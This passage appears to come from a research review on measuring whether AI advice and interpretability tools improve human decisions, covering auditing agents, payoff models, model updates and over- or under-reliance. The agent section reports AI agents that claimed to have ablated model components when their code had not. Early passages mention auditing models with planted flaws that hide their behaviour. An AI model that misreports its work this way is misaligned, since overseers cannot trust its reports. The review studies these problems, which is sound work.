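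That is a reason to test tools on better tasks, including natural flaws and models that hide what they are doing, but not a reason to skip testing. Anyone who recommends a tool to auditors is claiming that it will improve their decisions, and should have to show that it does. Researchers doing basic research can reasonably make a weaker claim, that they have explained how some part of a model works. Their explanation should at least predict what the model will do in new situations, because without that test a convincing but false explanation would look just as good.

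### When the investigator is an AI agent

AI agents already do much of this investigating, and the same standard applies to them. A tool's behavioral value for an agent is the difference between the agent's success with the tool and without it. Agents also make large samples practical. *AuditBench* called for 16 investigations of each of 56 models with each of 13 sets of tools, or 11,648 in all, which is more than human auditors could practically do.

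These results may not hold for people. Bricken and colleagues note that their agents sometimes failed in ways a person would not, such as losing track of a long investigation, which limits what we can conclude about the tools human auditors need. People may also be worse than agents at some of the work. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, human experts wrote descriptions of autoencoder features that scored 58%, compared with 82% for an AI agent and 84% for a simpler automated method. Those scores are a proxy for usefulness, and nobody used the descriptions to find a flaw.

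The results may not transfer to the next agent either. A more capable agent will extract more from an ordinary conversation, so a tool that only points out what is already there will help it less. A tool that supplies information from inside the model could become more valuable, because the agent will be better at interpreting that information. Evaluators therefore need to repeat the comparison when they change the agent.

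If a person makes the final decision, the evaluator also has to test whether the agent's report improves that decision. Bricken and colleagues built an agent to search widely for bad behavior. It found 7 of 10 planted flaws by producing many suspicious conversations, which a person then had to review. Tan (2025) argues in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* that agents can now run the experiments and that the bottleneck has become reviewing and trusting their work. He describes agents that claimed to have removed parts of a model to test their role, although their code had not done so.

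*Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) proposes a system in which a doctor comments on a model's diagnosis in ordinary language, and an agent chooses interpretability tools, explains the error and can adjust the model if asked. An evaluator could score the agent on how often it finds the true cause of an error. A trial would still have to test whether the doctor makes better diagnoses with the system and notices when the agent's explanation is wrong.

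## Accurate models whose mistakes people cannot anticipate

In the earlier example of 100 cases, the physician did better with the less accurate model because she could tell which of its answers were safe to accept. The model's accuracy on the cases she solved herself made no difference. A developer can therefore raise a model's accuracy without helping anyone, or even add mistakes where people have stopped looking for them.

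### When it pays to accept the advice

Bansal and colleagues, who compared AI advisers to doubles partners, worked out when a person should accept a model's answer. Suppose a physician sees the answer together with the model's confidence, p. The confidence is calibrated, so the model is right on 90% of the cases where it states 90%. She can accept the answer at no cost, or ignore it and solve the case herself, which takes effort worth k. A right decision pays 1, a wrong one costs b, and her own accuracy is a. Her average payoffs are:

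accept: p − b(1 − p) = (1 + b)p − b

solve: a − b(1 − a) − k = (1 + b)a − b − k

Accepting is at least as good as solving when:

p ≥ a − k/(1 + b)

The term k/(1 + b) is the accuracy she should be willing to give up to save herself the work. If she is always right on her own (a = 1), the penalty for effort is 0.5 and the penalty for a mistake is 1, she should accept answers with at least 75% confidence. If she were right only 80% of the time, the threshold would fall to 55%. If she were always right but the penalty for a mistake were 5, the threshold would rise to about 92%, and the model would save her work on far fewer cases.

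Any accuracy the model gains below the threshold is wasted. With a threshold of 75%, the physician earns 0.5 on every case she solves, whether the model would have been right on 50% of those cases or 74%. Here are two hypothetical models, each giving advice on 100 cases:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with 90% confidence, which she accepts | 50 | 70 |
| Cases she solves herself | 50, with 74% confidence | 30, with 50% confidence |
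| Model's accuracy | 82% | 78% |
| Average payoff to the team | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The first model is more accurate, but half of its answers fall just short of the confidence she needs.

Developers face this choice only if they can't build one model with both strengths. A model with 90% confidence on 70 cases and 74% on the other 30 would be more accurate than either model and would lead to decisions as good as the second's. The two goals conflict when a model is too simple to fit all the data, so that improving some answers makes others worse.

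### Results with simulated users

Bansal and colleagues trained models in the standard way, rewarding them for giving the right answer a high probability in every case. They then retrained the models to maximize the team's payoff, assuming a user who follows the rule above with a threshold of 75%. They used four real datasets and two artificial ones. They constructed one of the artificial datasets so that a linear model could become confident about more cases only by getting others wrong. The table shows linear models' results on that dataset and the four real ones, before and after retraining.

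| Data | Model's accuracy | Expected payoff | Realized payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed | 0.858 → 0.693 | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 |
| Credit risk (FICO) | 0.729 → 0.482 | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| German loans | 0.754 → 0.739 | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| Deaths in hospital | 0.881 → 0.877 | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
| Reoffending | 0.669 → 0.499 | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |

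On the constructed data, the model's accuracy fell by 16.5 points, but the team's expected payoff rose by 0.102. (The paper's text gives the new payoff as 0.606, slightly below the figure in its results table.) The realized payoff, which depends on whether each accepted answer was right, also rose. This confirms that the most accurate model of a given type can lead to a lower team payoff than a less accurate one.

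The realized payoff fell on all four real datasets, and it also fell when Bansal and colleagues used small neural networks. The way they calculated the expected payoff probably contributed. They scored each accepted answer by the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to each of its answers and is right 90% of the time. Accepting its answers earns 0.8 on average, but this calculation gives only 0.64, because a correct answer gets less than full credit when the model's confidence is below 100%. A model can therefore improve its score by overstating its confidence.

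Whether the credit and reoffending models were worth using also depends on the measure. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the accurate models left the team worse off than a person working alone, who earns 0.5. The expected payoffs support this (0.487 and 0.485), but the realized payoffs do not (0.575 and 0.520). After retraining, the credit model was always uncertain, so the simulated user solved every case and earned exactly 0.5.

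They also searched directly for the linear model with the highest realized payoff, using versions of the datasets simplified to two features. On new cases from the real datasets, the winning models' payoff differed from that of the most accurate models by −0.016 to +0.007. The most accurate model was therefore close to the best adviser on the real data, at least among models this simple. In the paper's abstract, they answer "No" to the question of whether the most accurate AI is the best teammate. Bansal (2021), in *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, changed the answer to "not necessarily", which fits these results better.

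These tests used a simulated user instead of real people. The simulated user was perfectly rational, trusted the model's stated confidence completely and was equally accurate on every case. Real users may see no confidence score or a badly calibrated one, and then have to learn from experience where the model fails.

### Learning where a model fails

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues studied this kind of learning with an online game. Workers judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI. They earned 4 cents for accepting right advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could also press a button that solved the case correctly but earned nothing. The true labels were random, so workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves and could do well only by learning which objects the AI got wrong.

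One worker had an AI that failed on small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker stopped accepting the AI's advice on small red circles but kept accepting it on small blue ones. The worker eventually realized that color didn't matter. Most of the worker's wrong decisions came before about the 45th object.

Workers earned less when the AI failed on two kinds of object instead of one, and generally also when the objects had more visible features. When the AI was wrong on 70% or 85% of one kind of object and never on others, workers' choices improved with practice. But when it was wrong on 85% of one kind and 15% of everything else, workers barely improved, and only about half made the best choice in a typical round.

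Weaker incentives may explain some of that last result. With errors on 15% of the other objects, accepting advice on them earns an average of 1 cent instead of 4, so workers lost little by pressing the button instead. Each version of the game had only 25 workers. Bansal and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude careless participants, which probably makes people look better at learning than they are.

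The game's payoffs show how valuable a recognizable pattern of mistakes can be. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and all its mistakes are on blue squares. A worker who knows this accepts its answers on all other objects and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. If the mistakes are scattered at random, the worker can only accept everything or nothing, and the AI has to be right 96% of the time for the worker to earn as much. The 96% figure depends on the heavy penalty for mistakes, which Bansal and colleagues chose to imitate high-stakes decisions.

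People can learn an error pattern even if it isn't intuitive. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to lower bids more because they are more surprising. The difference (23 cents against 25) was not significant.

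Whether a tool's failures match people's expectations may matter separately from how clearly people can see the pattern in those failures. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else, yet people rely on it without hesitation because they know exactly what it can do. In the experiment, both patterns of failure were probably about equally easy to see.

The error rate itself also had surprisingly little effect on participants' bids. If they had expected the tool to succeed as often as in the demonstration, the most they could bid without losing money on average would have fallen from 45 cents to 25, but their actual bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, which gave them a reason to bid less overall but only partly explains why their bids fell so little.

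### Guessing what a language model can do

People use language models for so many purposes that they can't learn from experience how well a model does at each one, so they have to generalize from a few answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, give an example in which generalizing makes a more capable model worse to use. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. A user who tries both may correctly conclude that the first is good only for arithmetic, but wrongly conclude that the second can do all mathematics.

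With ten questions of each type, the user gets 10 right answers and no wrong ones from the first model, and 20 right and 10 wrong from the second. If a right answer earns 1 point, the second model is worse only if a wrong answer loses more than 1 point. So a lower success rate on the questions people choose is not always a reason to prefer the weaker model, because people may get more done with the stronger one.

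Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of how people generalize. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its response to a different question, and then revised the estimate if they wished. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not change their estimate. The researchers trained a program to predict these revisions and used it to simulate which questions people would give to various models. When mistakes did little harm, larger models did better. When mistakes did serious harm, the largest models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than smaller ones because a few good answers made people overconfident. GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so the result may not hold for current ones. The result is also based on predicted beliefs rather than choices that people made.

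Another approach is to tell people where a model fails. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for types of school mathematics problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such types, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The more accurate GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. A user could learn that one type more easily, but would then be prepared for a much smaller share of the model's mistakes. This is partly due to the fixed cut-off, since a more accurate model will have fewer topics on which it fails that often. A lower cut-off could include more topics, but a warning about a topic where the model is wrong once in 50 times gives people little reason to check any particular answer.

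Stringham and colleagues found that teaching people a model's failure patterns helped them anticipate its errors but did not raise team accuracy. People also need to be able to solve the problem themselves, as in the experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong.

### Updates that introduce new mistakes

Once people have learned where a model fails, a new version can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, describe a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95% accuracy whether patients will return to hospital. After a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on them.

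Suppose that in 1,000 cases the old model made 50 mistakes, all on younger patients, and a doctor caught every one because she checked its answers for those patients. The new model makes only 20 mistakes, but they are all on elderly patients, whose answers she no longer checks. She misses all 20, so she makes more mistakes with the new model than she did with the old one.

Bansal and colleagues tested such updates in the assembly-line game, with the same payoffs. Workers judged 150 objects, and after the 75th the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. There were three kinds of update:

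- In the first, the AI became more accurate, but its mistakes still followed the same pattern.
- In the second, the pattern became narrower. An AI that had failed on all blue squares might now fail only on small blue squares, so it made no mistakes that a worker had not already learned to expect.
- In the third, the AI began to fail on objects it had previously judged correctly.

Compatible updates, which added no new errors, raised workers' scores. When an update did add new errors, workers earned less than they would have with the old, less accurate AI, because they kept accepting bad advice until they learned the new pattern of mistakes.

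Because of the payoffs, the update could easily do more harm than good. A worker who knew the old pattern perfectly would earn 3.2 cents per object on average, and one who knew the new pattern perfectly would earn 3.4. The update was therefore worth at most about 15 cents over the remaining 75 objects, less than the 16 cents a worker lost by accepting a single piece of wrong advice.

This kind of harm can be temporary. Scores settled again once workers had adjusted, and over enough objects they would score higher in total with the more accurate AI. But if a worker accepted three pieces of wrong advice before learning the new pattern, it would take 240 objects at 0.2 cents each to make up the loss. With frequent updates, people could spend much of their time relearning when the AI is wrong. The game also gave immediate feedback, and a doctor without it could take much longer to notice the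 AI's new mistakes.

Telling users that a model has been updated may help, but it doesn't show them where to be careful. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites one study in which people often kept trusting a model after an update had made it worse, and another in which notifying users of an update helped repair trust after failures. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) notes that when a new version answers a familiar kind of case differently, users may be unable to tell whether it has improved or got worse.

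### Measuring compatibility and training for it

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves earlier successes with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

A compatibility score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. To see how compatible updates are under ordinary training, the researchers trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, for three prediction tasks and two types of model. The second model always predicted better, but compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score was for a linear model that predicted deaths in hospital, where the update got wrong 60% of the cases the old version had got right.

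The new version could score 0.40 and still be right at least as often as the old one only if the old one was right on no more than 62.5% of cases. Bansal and colleagues measured improvement by how well the models ranked patients by risk, so the new version could have ranked them better but made more wrong yes-or-no predictions. An update with 25 times as much training data is also a bigger change than many models go through.

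An update can have a high compatibility score and still be harmful, because the score counts all cases equally. In the example of the elderly patients, the update preserves 930 of the old model's 950 right answers, for a compatibility score of 0.98, but all 20 new mistakes are in cases the doctor no longer checks. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define a local compatibility score that counts only the cases where a particular user trusted the old model. This better reflects the harm to that user, but the developer has to know when each user trusts the model.

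To make updates more compatible, they add a penalty to the usual measure of error that training tries to reduce:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × ordinary loss on cases the old version got right

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If it is 1, a mistake on a case that the old version got right counts twice as much as any other mistake. Raising λ at first improved compatibility with little loss of predictive performance, but raising it further led to larger losses. The penalty also worked better than training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, which can copy the old model's mistakes and its badly calibrated confidence. Bansal and colleagues tested the penalty only on data, so its effect on people's decisions is inferred from the game.

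Researchers are still developing methods of this kind. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) deals with image classifiers that have to learn new categories. Its method preserves the margin by which the model scores the right answer above the others in the old categories, but this can make the model learn the new categories less well.

### Updates to language models

Improved versions of language models also get some questions wrong that earlier versions got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open models, including Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. They call a right answer that becomes wrong a negative flip. The share of the old version's right answers that flip is 1 minus the compatibility score.

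In their five main comparisons, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. Yet on one set of programming problems, where the older versions had solved between 121 and 296, each updated model failed on 17 to 40 of the problems its older version had solved, so every update lost more than 5% of them. Some of the new mistakes were on easy questions. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

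If flips happened only where the old version had low confidence, users who already checked those answers would be fairly safe. Sheng and Lu compared answers that flipped with answers that stayed right, and measured how often the old version's confidence was lower on the one that flipped. Chance would give 50%. On a set of multiple-choice questions, confidence was lower on the flipped answer 74% to 84% of the time, depending on the update. On a smaller set of programming problems, the range was 44% to 64%, so low confidence gave little or no warning of a flip.

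No other signal worked well across all tasks and updates. The new version's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. Comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text often helped with harder mathematics and programming. An ordinary user of a commercial chatbot couldn't make that comparison, because it requires running both versions with access to their internal probabilities.

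Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version. This repairs some flips but loses some of the new version's improvements. Only one of three examples they describe showed a clear gain, of 1.8 percentage points, and they had chosen the warning signal after seeing the results.

All of these models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current ones, and answered without an explicit reasoning phase. The study had no human users, so it can't show how many of the flips would have misled someone. A programmer who tests every solution would catch many of the broken ones, while someone who had stopped checking a familiar kind of question would not.

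## How better advice can reduce attention or be counted twice

A more accurate model can also lead to worse decisions by changing how people use what they already know. They may stop examining cases themselves if the model's advice is usually right, and they may count evidence twice if the model relies on evidence they already have. Experiments have found less harm from these effects than the theory allows.

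### When checking stops being worth the effort

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua analyzes a recruiter who decides whether to interview each candidate. An AI gives the recruiter a probability that the candidate is suitable. The recruiter can either act on that probability, which takes no effort, or check the application, which takes effort but always reveals the right answer.

As in Bansal and colleagues' rule for accepting advice, checking is worthwhile only if the recruiter is still unsure enough after seeing the AI's advice. If the effort of checking counts as much as 0.2 of a correct decision, the recruiter checks only candidates whose chance of being suitable is between 20% and 80%.

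A more accurate AI leaves fewer candidates in that range. It is right more often about the rest, but the recruiter no longer catches its mistakes about them. The table applies Dell'Acqua's formulas to a pool in which half the candidates are suitable. The last column drops the assumption that checking always gives the right answer.

| AI's accuracy alone | Candidates checked, if checking is always right | Right decisions, if checking is always right | Right decisions, if checking is right 90% of the time |
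|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| 70% | 75% | 97.0% | 86.2% |
| 75% | 60% | 96.0% | 87.0% |
| 80% | 45% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| 85% | 32% | 95.9% | 90.9% |
| 90% | 20% | 96.8% | 93.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

If checking always gives the right answer, the accuracy of the recruiter's decisions falls as the AI improves, until the AI is right about 80% of the time, and then recovers. The recruiter isn't being careless, because their average payoff after subtracting effort keeps rising, from 0.80 with an AI that guesses to 0.84 with the 75% AI, 0.90 with the 85% AI and 1 with a perfect one. But an employer who benefits from the decisions without doing the checking may prefer a less accurate AI.

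This result depends largely on the assumption that checking is perfect. Under that assumption, a recruiter with a useless AI makes no mistakes, so no AI could improve accuracy. If checking is right only 90% of the time, accuracy still falls at first as the AI improves, but an AI that is right more than about 83% of the time leads to better decisions than no AI. Replacing a 75% AI with an 85% one then raises accuracy by almost 4 points. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that with imperfect checking the curve would end higher than it starts.

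Dell'Acqua also proves that people who underestimate the AI make better decisions, because they check more often. That result depends on perfect checking too, because someone who is often wrong can lose accuracy by distrusting a good model.

### The experiment with recruiters

To test the theory, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters from a freelance platform. Each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job and was told to consider only mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken a numeracy test as part of an international survey of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua could score each decision against the applicant's test result.

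The experiment randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. The instructions stated the AI's accuracy. Recruiters judged the first four applications alone and the next eight with their AI, and learned after each whether they had been right. The results include only the remaining 32 applications, for which recruiters got no feedback. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

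The main analysis leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The table shows each estimated effect added to the average for recruiters without AI. The ten-point score combines the decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, so a confident right answer scores highest and a confident wrong answer scores lowest.

| AI | Followed the AI | Right decisions | Ten-point score | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
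|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 8.1 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect AIs were less accurate. The evidence is a borderline difference on the ten-point score (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). The share of right decisions differed by only 1 percentage point between the groups (p of about 0.5), with a margin of error of about 3 points. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the better AI led to worse interview decisions. The weaker AI may mainly have helped recruiters match their confidence to whether they were right.

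The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI. But they did not click on significantly more information, so they may have spent the extra time wondering whether to believe the AI. Recruiters with the 85% AI worked about as fast as those without AI. This suggests that the weaker AI slowed people down, not that the better one made them less attentive than they would have been alone. Even if the 1-point gain in accuracy is real, each extra correct decision took almost 20 more minutes of work.

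The comparison with the AI alone fits even less well with the idea that people paid too little attention, because their main problem was rejecting good advice. If the recruiters had accepted every recommendation from the 85% AI without looking at a single résumé, they would have been right about 85% of the time instead of 74%. They also overrode the perfect AI on 15% of applications, although their instructions said it was right more than 99% of the time.

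The AI's effect on accuracy seems to have depended on recruiters' experience. The 75% AI raised accuracy by 3.1 points among experienced recruiters and 0.4 points among the others, while the 85% AI raised it by 1.0 points among experienced recruiters and 2.5 points among the others. This fits the theory, since people gain from checking only if they can add something. But the estimates for the less experienced recruiters have margins of error of 5 to 7 points. With the perfect AI, experienced recruiters gained less than the others (10.9 points against 16.8), presumably because they trusted their own judgment more.

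### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also misuse good advice while paying full attention. Suppose a physician starts with even odds that a patient has a disease. A shadow on the X-ray favors disease by 3 to 1, and her physical examination favors health by 5 to 1. Together these give odds of 3 to 5, or a 37.5% chance of disease. An AI that has seen only the X-ray reports a 75% chance because of the same shadow. If she treats its report as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds by 3 again, gets 9 to 5, and wrongly concludes that disease is more likely than not.

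Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, worked out when it does harm. They treat evidence as a collection of cues that vary in how reliably they point to the answer. Overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Trust is the weight the person gives to the AI's evidence, where 1 means taking it at face value and 0.5 means giving it half that weight.

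Let h be the strength of the person's evidence, m the strength of the AI's, o the overlap and t the trust. When both answers are equally likely beforehand, the person alone is right with probability Φ(√(h/2)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The same formula with m gives the AI's accuracy. If the person ignores the overlap completely:

team accuracy = Φ( (h + tm) / √(2h + 2t(t + 2o)m) )

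The numerator grows with the total evidence. The denominator measures how much that total varies by chance. Overlap increases the denominator because a misleading cue counts twice when it is included in both the person's evidence and the AI's.

An ideal reasoner would correct for the overlap and could never do worse with the AI than without it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, states that advice does harm whenever the loss from misusing it is greater than the value of the new information it provides.

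For a person who is right 76.0% of the time alone, fully trusts the AI and ignores the overlap, the formula gives these ranges of AI accuracy:

| Overlap | Person alone does best | Team does best | AI alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Never | Below 86.2% | Above 86.2% |
| 0.5 | Never | Below 81.6% | Above 81.6% |
| 0.7 | Below 67.3% | 67.3% to 78.8% | Above 78.8% |
| 0.9 | Below 73.6% | 73.6% to 76.8% | Above 76.8% |
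| 1.0 | Below 76.0% | Never | Above 76.0% |

More overlap shrinks the range in which the team does best from both ends. Lower trust limits the harm from a weak AI but wastes more of a strong one. With overlap of 0.9 and trust of 0.5, the team beats the person once the AI is 70.8% accurate instead of 73.6%. With overlap of 0.5, however, the AI alone overtakes the team at 80.0% instead of 81.6%. (These ranges also bear on when to withhold advice or automate, which the next section takes up.)

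### A better AI and a slightly worse team

The case with overlap of 0.9 and full trust shows how improving the AI can reduce accuracy. The person's 76.0% accuracy corresponds to h = 1. An AI with m = 0.10 is right about 59% of the time, and one with m = 0.29 about 65%.

weaker AI: 1.10 / √(2 + 5.6 × 0.10) = 0.688, so the team is right 75.4% of the time

better AI: 1.29 / √(2 + 5.6 × 0.29) = 0.678, so the team is right 75.1% of the time

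The better AI has more evidence, but nine-tenths of it repeats what the person knows. At this level of AI accuracy, the harm from double counting grows faster than the benefit of the tenth that is new. Once the AI is more than 65% accurate, further improvements raise team accuracy again, but the team doesn't get back to 76.0% until the AI reaches 73.6%.

The loss is small. Improving the AI leads to about three fewer right decisions per 1,000, and even at its worst the team makes only nine more mistakes per 1,000 than the person alone. A trial would need more than 300,000 independent judgments per group to detect the difference between the two AIs reliably. Even an ideal reasoner would gain less than a tenth of a point by using the better AI.

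In this case the AI is also much less accurate than the person. Under the formula, a team can do worse than the person alone only if the AI is less accurate than the person, whatever the overlap and trust. Once the AI is at least as accurate as the person, improving it further always makes the team more accurate, provided overlap and trust don't change. Double counting alone is therefore a poor reason to choose a weaker model over a stronger one when both are more accurate than the person. But it can still leave the team far less accurate than the combined evidence would allow.

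These conclusions depend on a simple model in which every right answer counts the same and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Exaggerated confidence could do more harm when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. For example, double counting could make the physician confident enough to choose risky surgery that isn't warranted, even when she is right that disease is likely.

### What happened with two chatbots

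*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) provides data on people using a stronger or a weaker AI for the same questions. Online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, drawn from a set of 396, and earned 10 cents per right answer. Each worker could talk freely with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, both now old models. Some answered each question alone before using the AI, while others used it from the start.

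GPT-4o alone was 25 points more accurate than Llama on average. People using GPT-4o were still more accurate than people using Llama, but only by 9 points if they went straight to the AI and 5 points if they first answered on their own. Among people who answered first, AI help corrected 54% of wrong answers and made 10% of right answers wrong.

Part of the shrinkage came from the AI not giving people the right answer, rather than from attention or double counting. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which people gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right by itself. GPT-4o had given them the right answer in only 36% of those conversations. Usually it gave no clear answer or a wrong one, often because the person had asked a different question or left out something important.

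Kong and colleagues reanalyzed the cases in which people answered first and the AI then gave a definite answer. This left 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. People were right 61.2% of the time alone and 82.4% with AI.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answers in these conversations | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| People's final answers | 85.1% | 79.5% |

People using GPT-4o did significantly worse than if they had accepted its every answer. With Llama, the difference between the team and the AI alone was too small to distinguish from chance. The two models differed in how much they helped almost entirely because they differed in how often they were right. In cases with the same combination of right and wrong answers from the person and the AI, people responded to both models in much the same way, so there is no sign that the better model made them less careful.

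Kong and colleagues estimate that workers gave the AI's evidence only 0.285 of the weight it deserved. This figure probably overstates how much the workers distrusted the AI, because the researchers measured its evidence using information the workers didn't have. They used the AI's accuracy over about 50 separate attempts at each question, and if it was right every time, they treated its answer as 99.5% certain. The workers saw only one conversation, so they had no way of knowing how accurate the AI was across attempts.

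The data are also a weak test of double counting. Kong and colleagues' preferred method puts the overlap at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. With trust of 0.285, ignoring the overlap could make a team do worse than the person alone only if the overlap were above about 0.86. These estimates are uncertain, because another method gives 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama, which reverses their order. The methods also disagree about how much of the overlap people accounted for, with one suggesting about a third and the other all of it.

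Kong and colleagues also simulated a rule that chose between the person's answer and the AI's using the person's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on the question. The rule followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements, while the workers followed it in 70%. Using the rule would have raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers. Unlike the rule, the workers could read the AI's reasoning, which may have helped them spot its mistakes.

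### What happened with radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger test of double counting, because the people and the AI examined the same X-rays. In the study, 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of various chest conditions in patients from 324 past cases. Sometimes they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the averaged opinion of a panel of five experienced specialists.

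The AI, an academic system from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to its own but did not make them more accurate on average, even though useful information was available. Clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, and an ideal combination of a radiologist's estimate with the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

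Gains and losses cancel out in the average. The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but did harm when they were already confident that a condition was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this pattern to both double counting and too little trust. Imagine a condition that affects 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a hazy patch and puts the chance of the condition at 40%, while the AI's estimate from the same X-ray is 30%. If the AI's estimate already reflects everything she saw, she should lower hers to about 30%. But 30% is three times the usual rate, so if she treats the AI as an independent opinion, she takes its estimate as further evidence of disease. If she gave that evidence full weight, her estimate would rise to 72%. With a weight of 0.26, the value Agarwal and colleagues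 estimated, it would still rise to 49%, so low trust makes her mistake smaller but still leaves her moving in the wrong direction.

The radiologists did behave this way. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, its help raised their estimates, though an ideal reasoner would have lowered them. Someone who gave the AI too little weight but allowed for the overlap would also have improved at every level of AI confidence. Of the explanations the researchers compared, only one that included double counting reproduced the losses.

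Reduced attention is a less likely explanation, because radiologists took 4% longer with the AI and bonuses for accuracy did not significantly change the AI's effects. Time is an imperfect measure of attention, though, since radiologists may take longer just because they have an extra number to read. The researchers also did not preregister this part of the analysis, so a new experiment to test double counting would be valuable.

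People gave the AI's evidence similar weight in the two studies, 0.285 in the chatbot study and 0.26 in the radiology study, although the methods differ. Yet AI help raised accuracy by 21 points in the chatbot study and made no average difference in the radiology study. A likely reason is that the chatbots had much information that the online workers lacked, while the radiologists could see most of what their AI had used.

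### Telling the two mechanisms apart

Reduced attention is a risk when people could improve on the advice by working harder but the advice makes that work seem unnecessary. It can happen even if the person and the AI have entirely different evidence, and even if the AI is more accurate than the person. Double counting requires shared evidence and can affect someone who examines every case closely. The two problems have different remedies, but an evaluator who sees only team accuracy can't tell which has occurred. Paying people more for correct decisions may reduce inattention, but it won't stop double counting by someone who doesn't know that the evidence overlaps.

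| Measurement | If people pay less attention | If people count evidence twice |
|---|---|---|
| Time and information examined | Fall as the AI's stated accuracy rises | Need not change |
| Larger reward for right answers | Reduces the harm | Has little effect |
| AI with the same accuracy but different evidence | The harm remains | The harm shrinks |
| Stated probabilities | Move towards the AI's | Can move further from the AI's, as in the X-ray example |

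To measure these effects, an evaluator needs each person's probability estimate for a case before and after the advice, the AI's estimate, the correct answer, and a record of what the person examined. Double counting may not show up at all in yes-or-no answers. If the person and the AI have equally strong evidence, ignoring the overlap in that evidence makes the person too confident but, in Kong and colleagues' model, never changes which answer looks more likely.

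The most useful comparison is between AIs that are equally accurate but differ in how much their information overlaps with what the person already knows. For example, one AI could read the X-ray that a radiologist has already seen, while another reads blood tests that she hasn't. If she gives both the same weight, she is ignoring the overlap. Kong and colleagues propose a similar comparison, but each worker in *ChatBench* used only one AI, and the two models differed in accuracy as well as overlap.

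Overlap is hard to measure. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) uses the correlation between the person's errors and the AI's, which an evaluator can calculate from answers alone. But a person and an AI that rely on different evidence can still err on the same cases, because some cases are difficult for everyone. An evaluator can avoid this problem by controlling what each of them sees.

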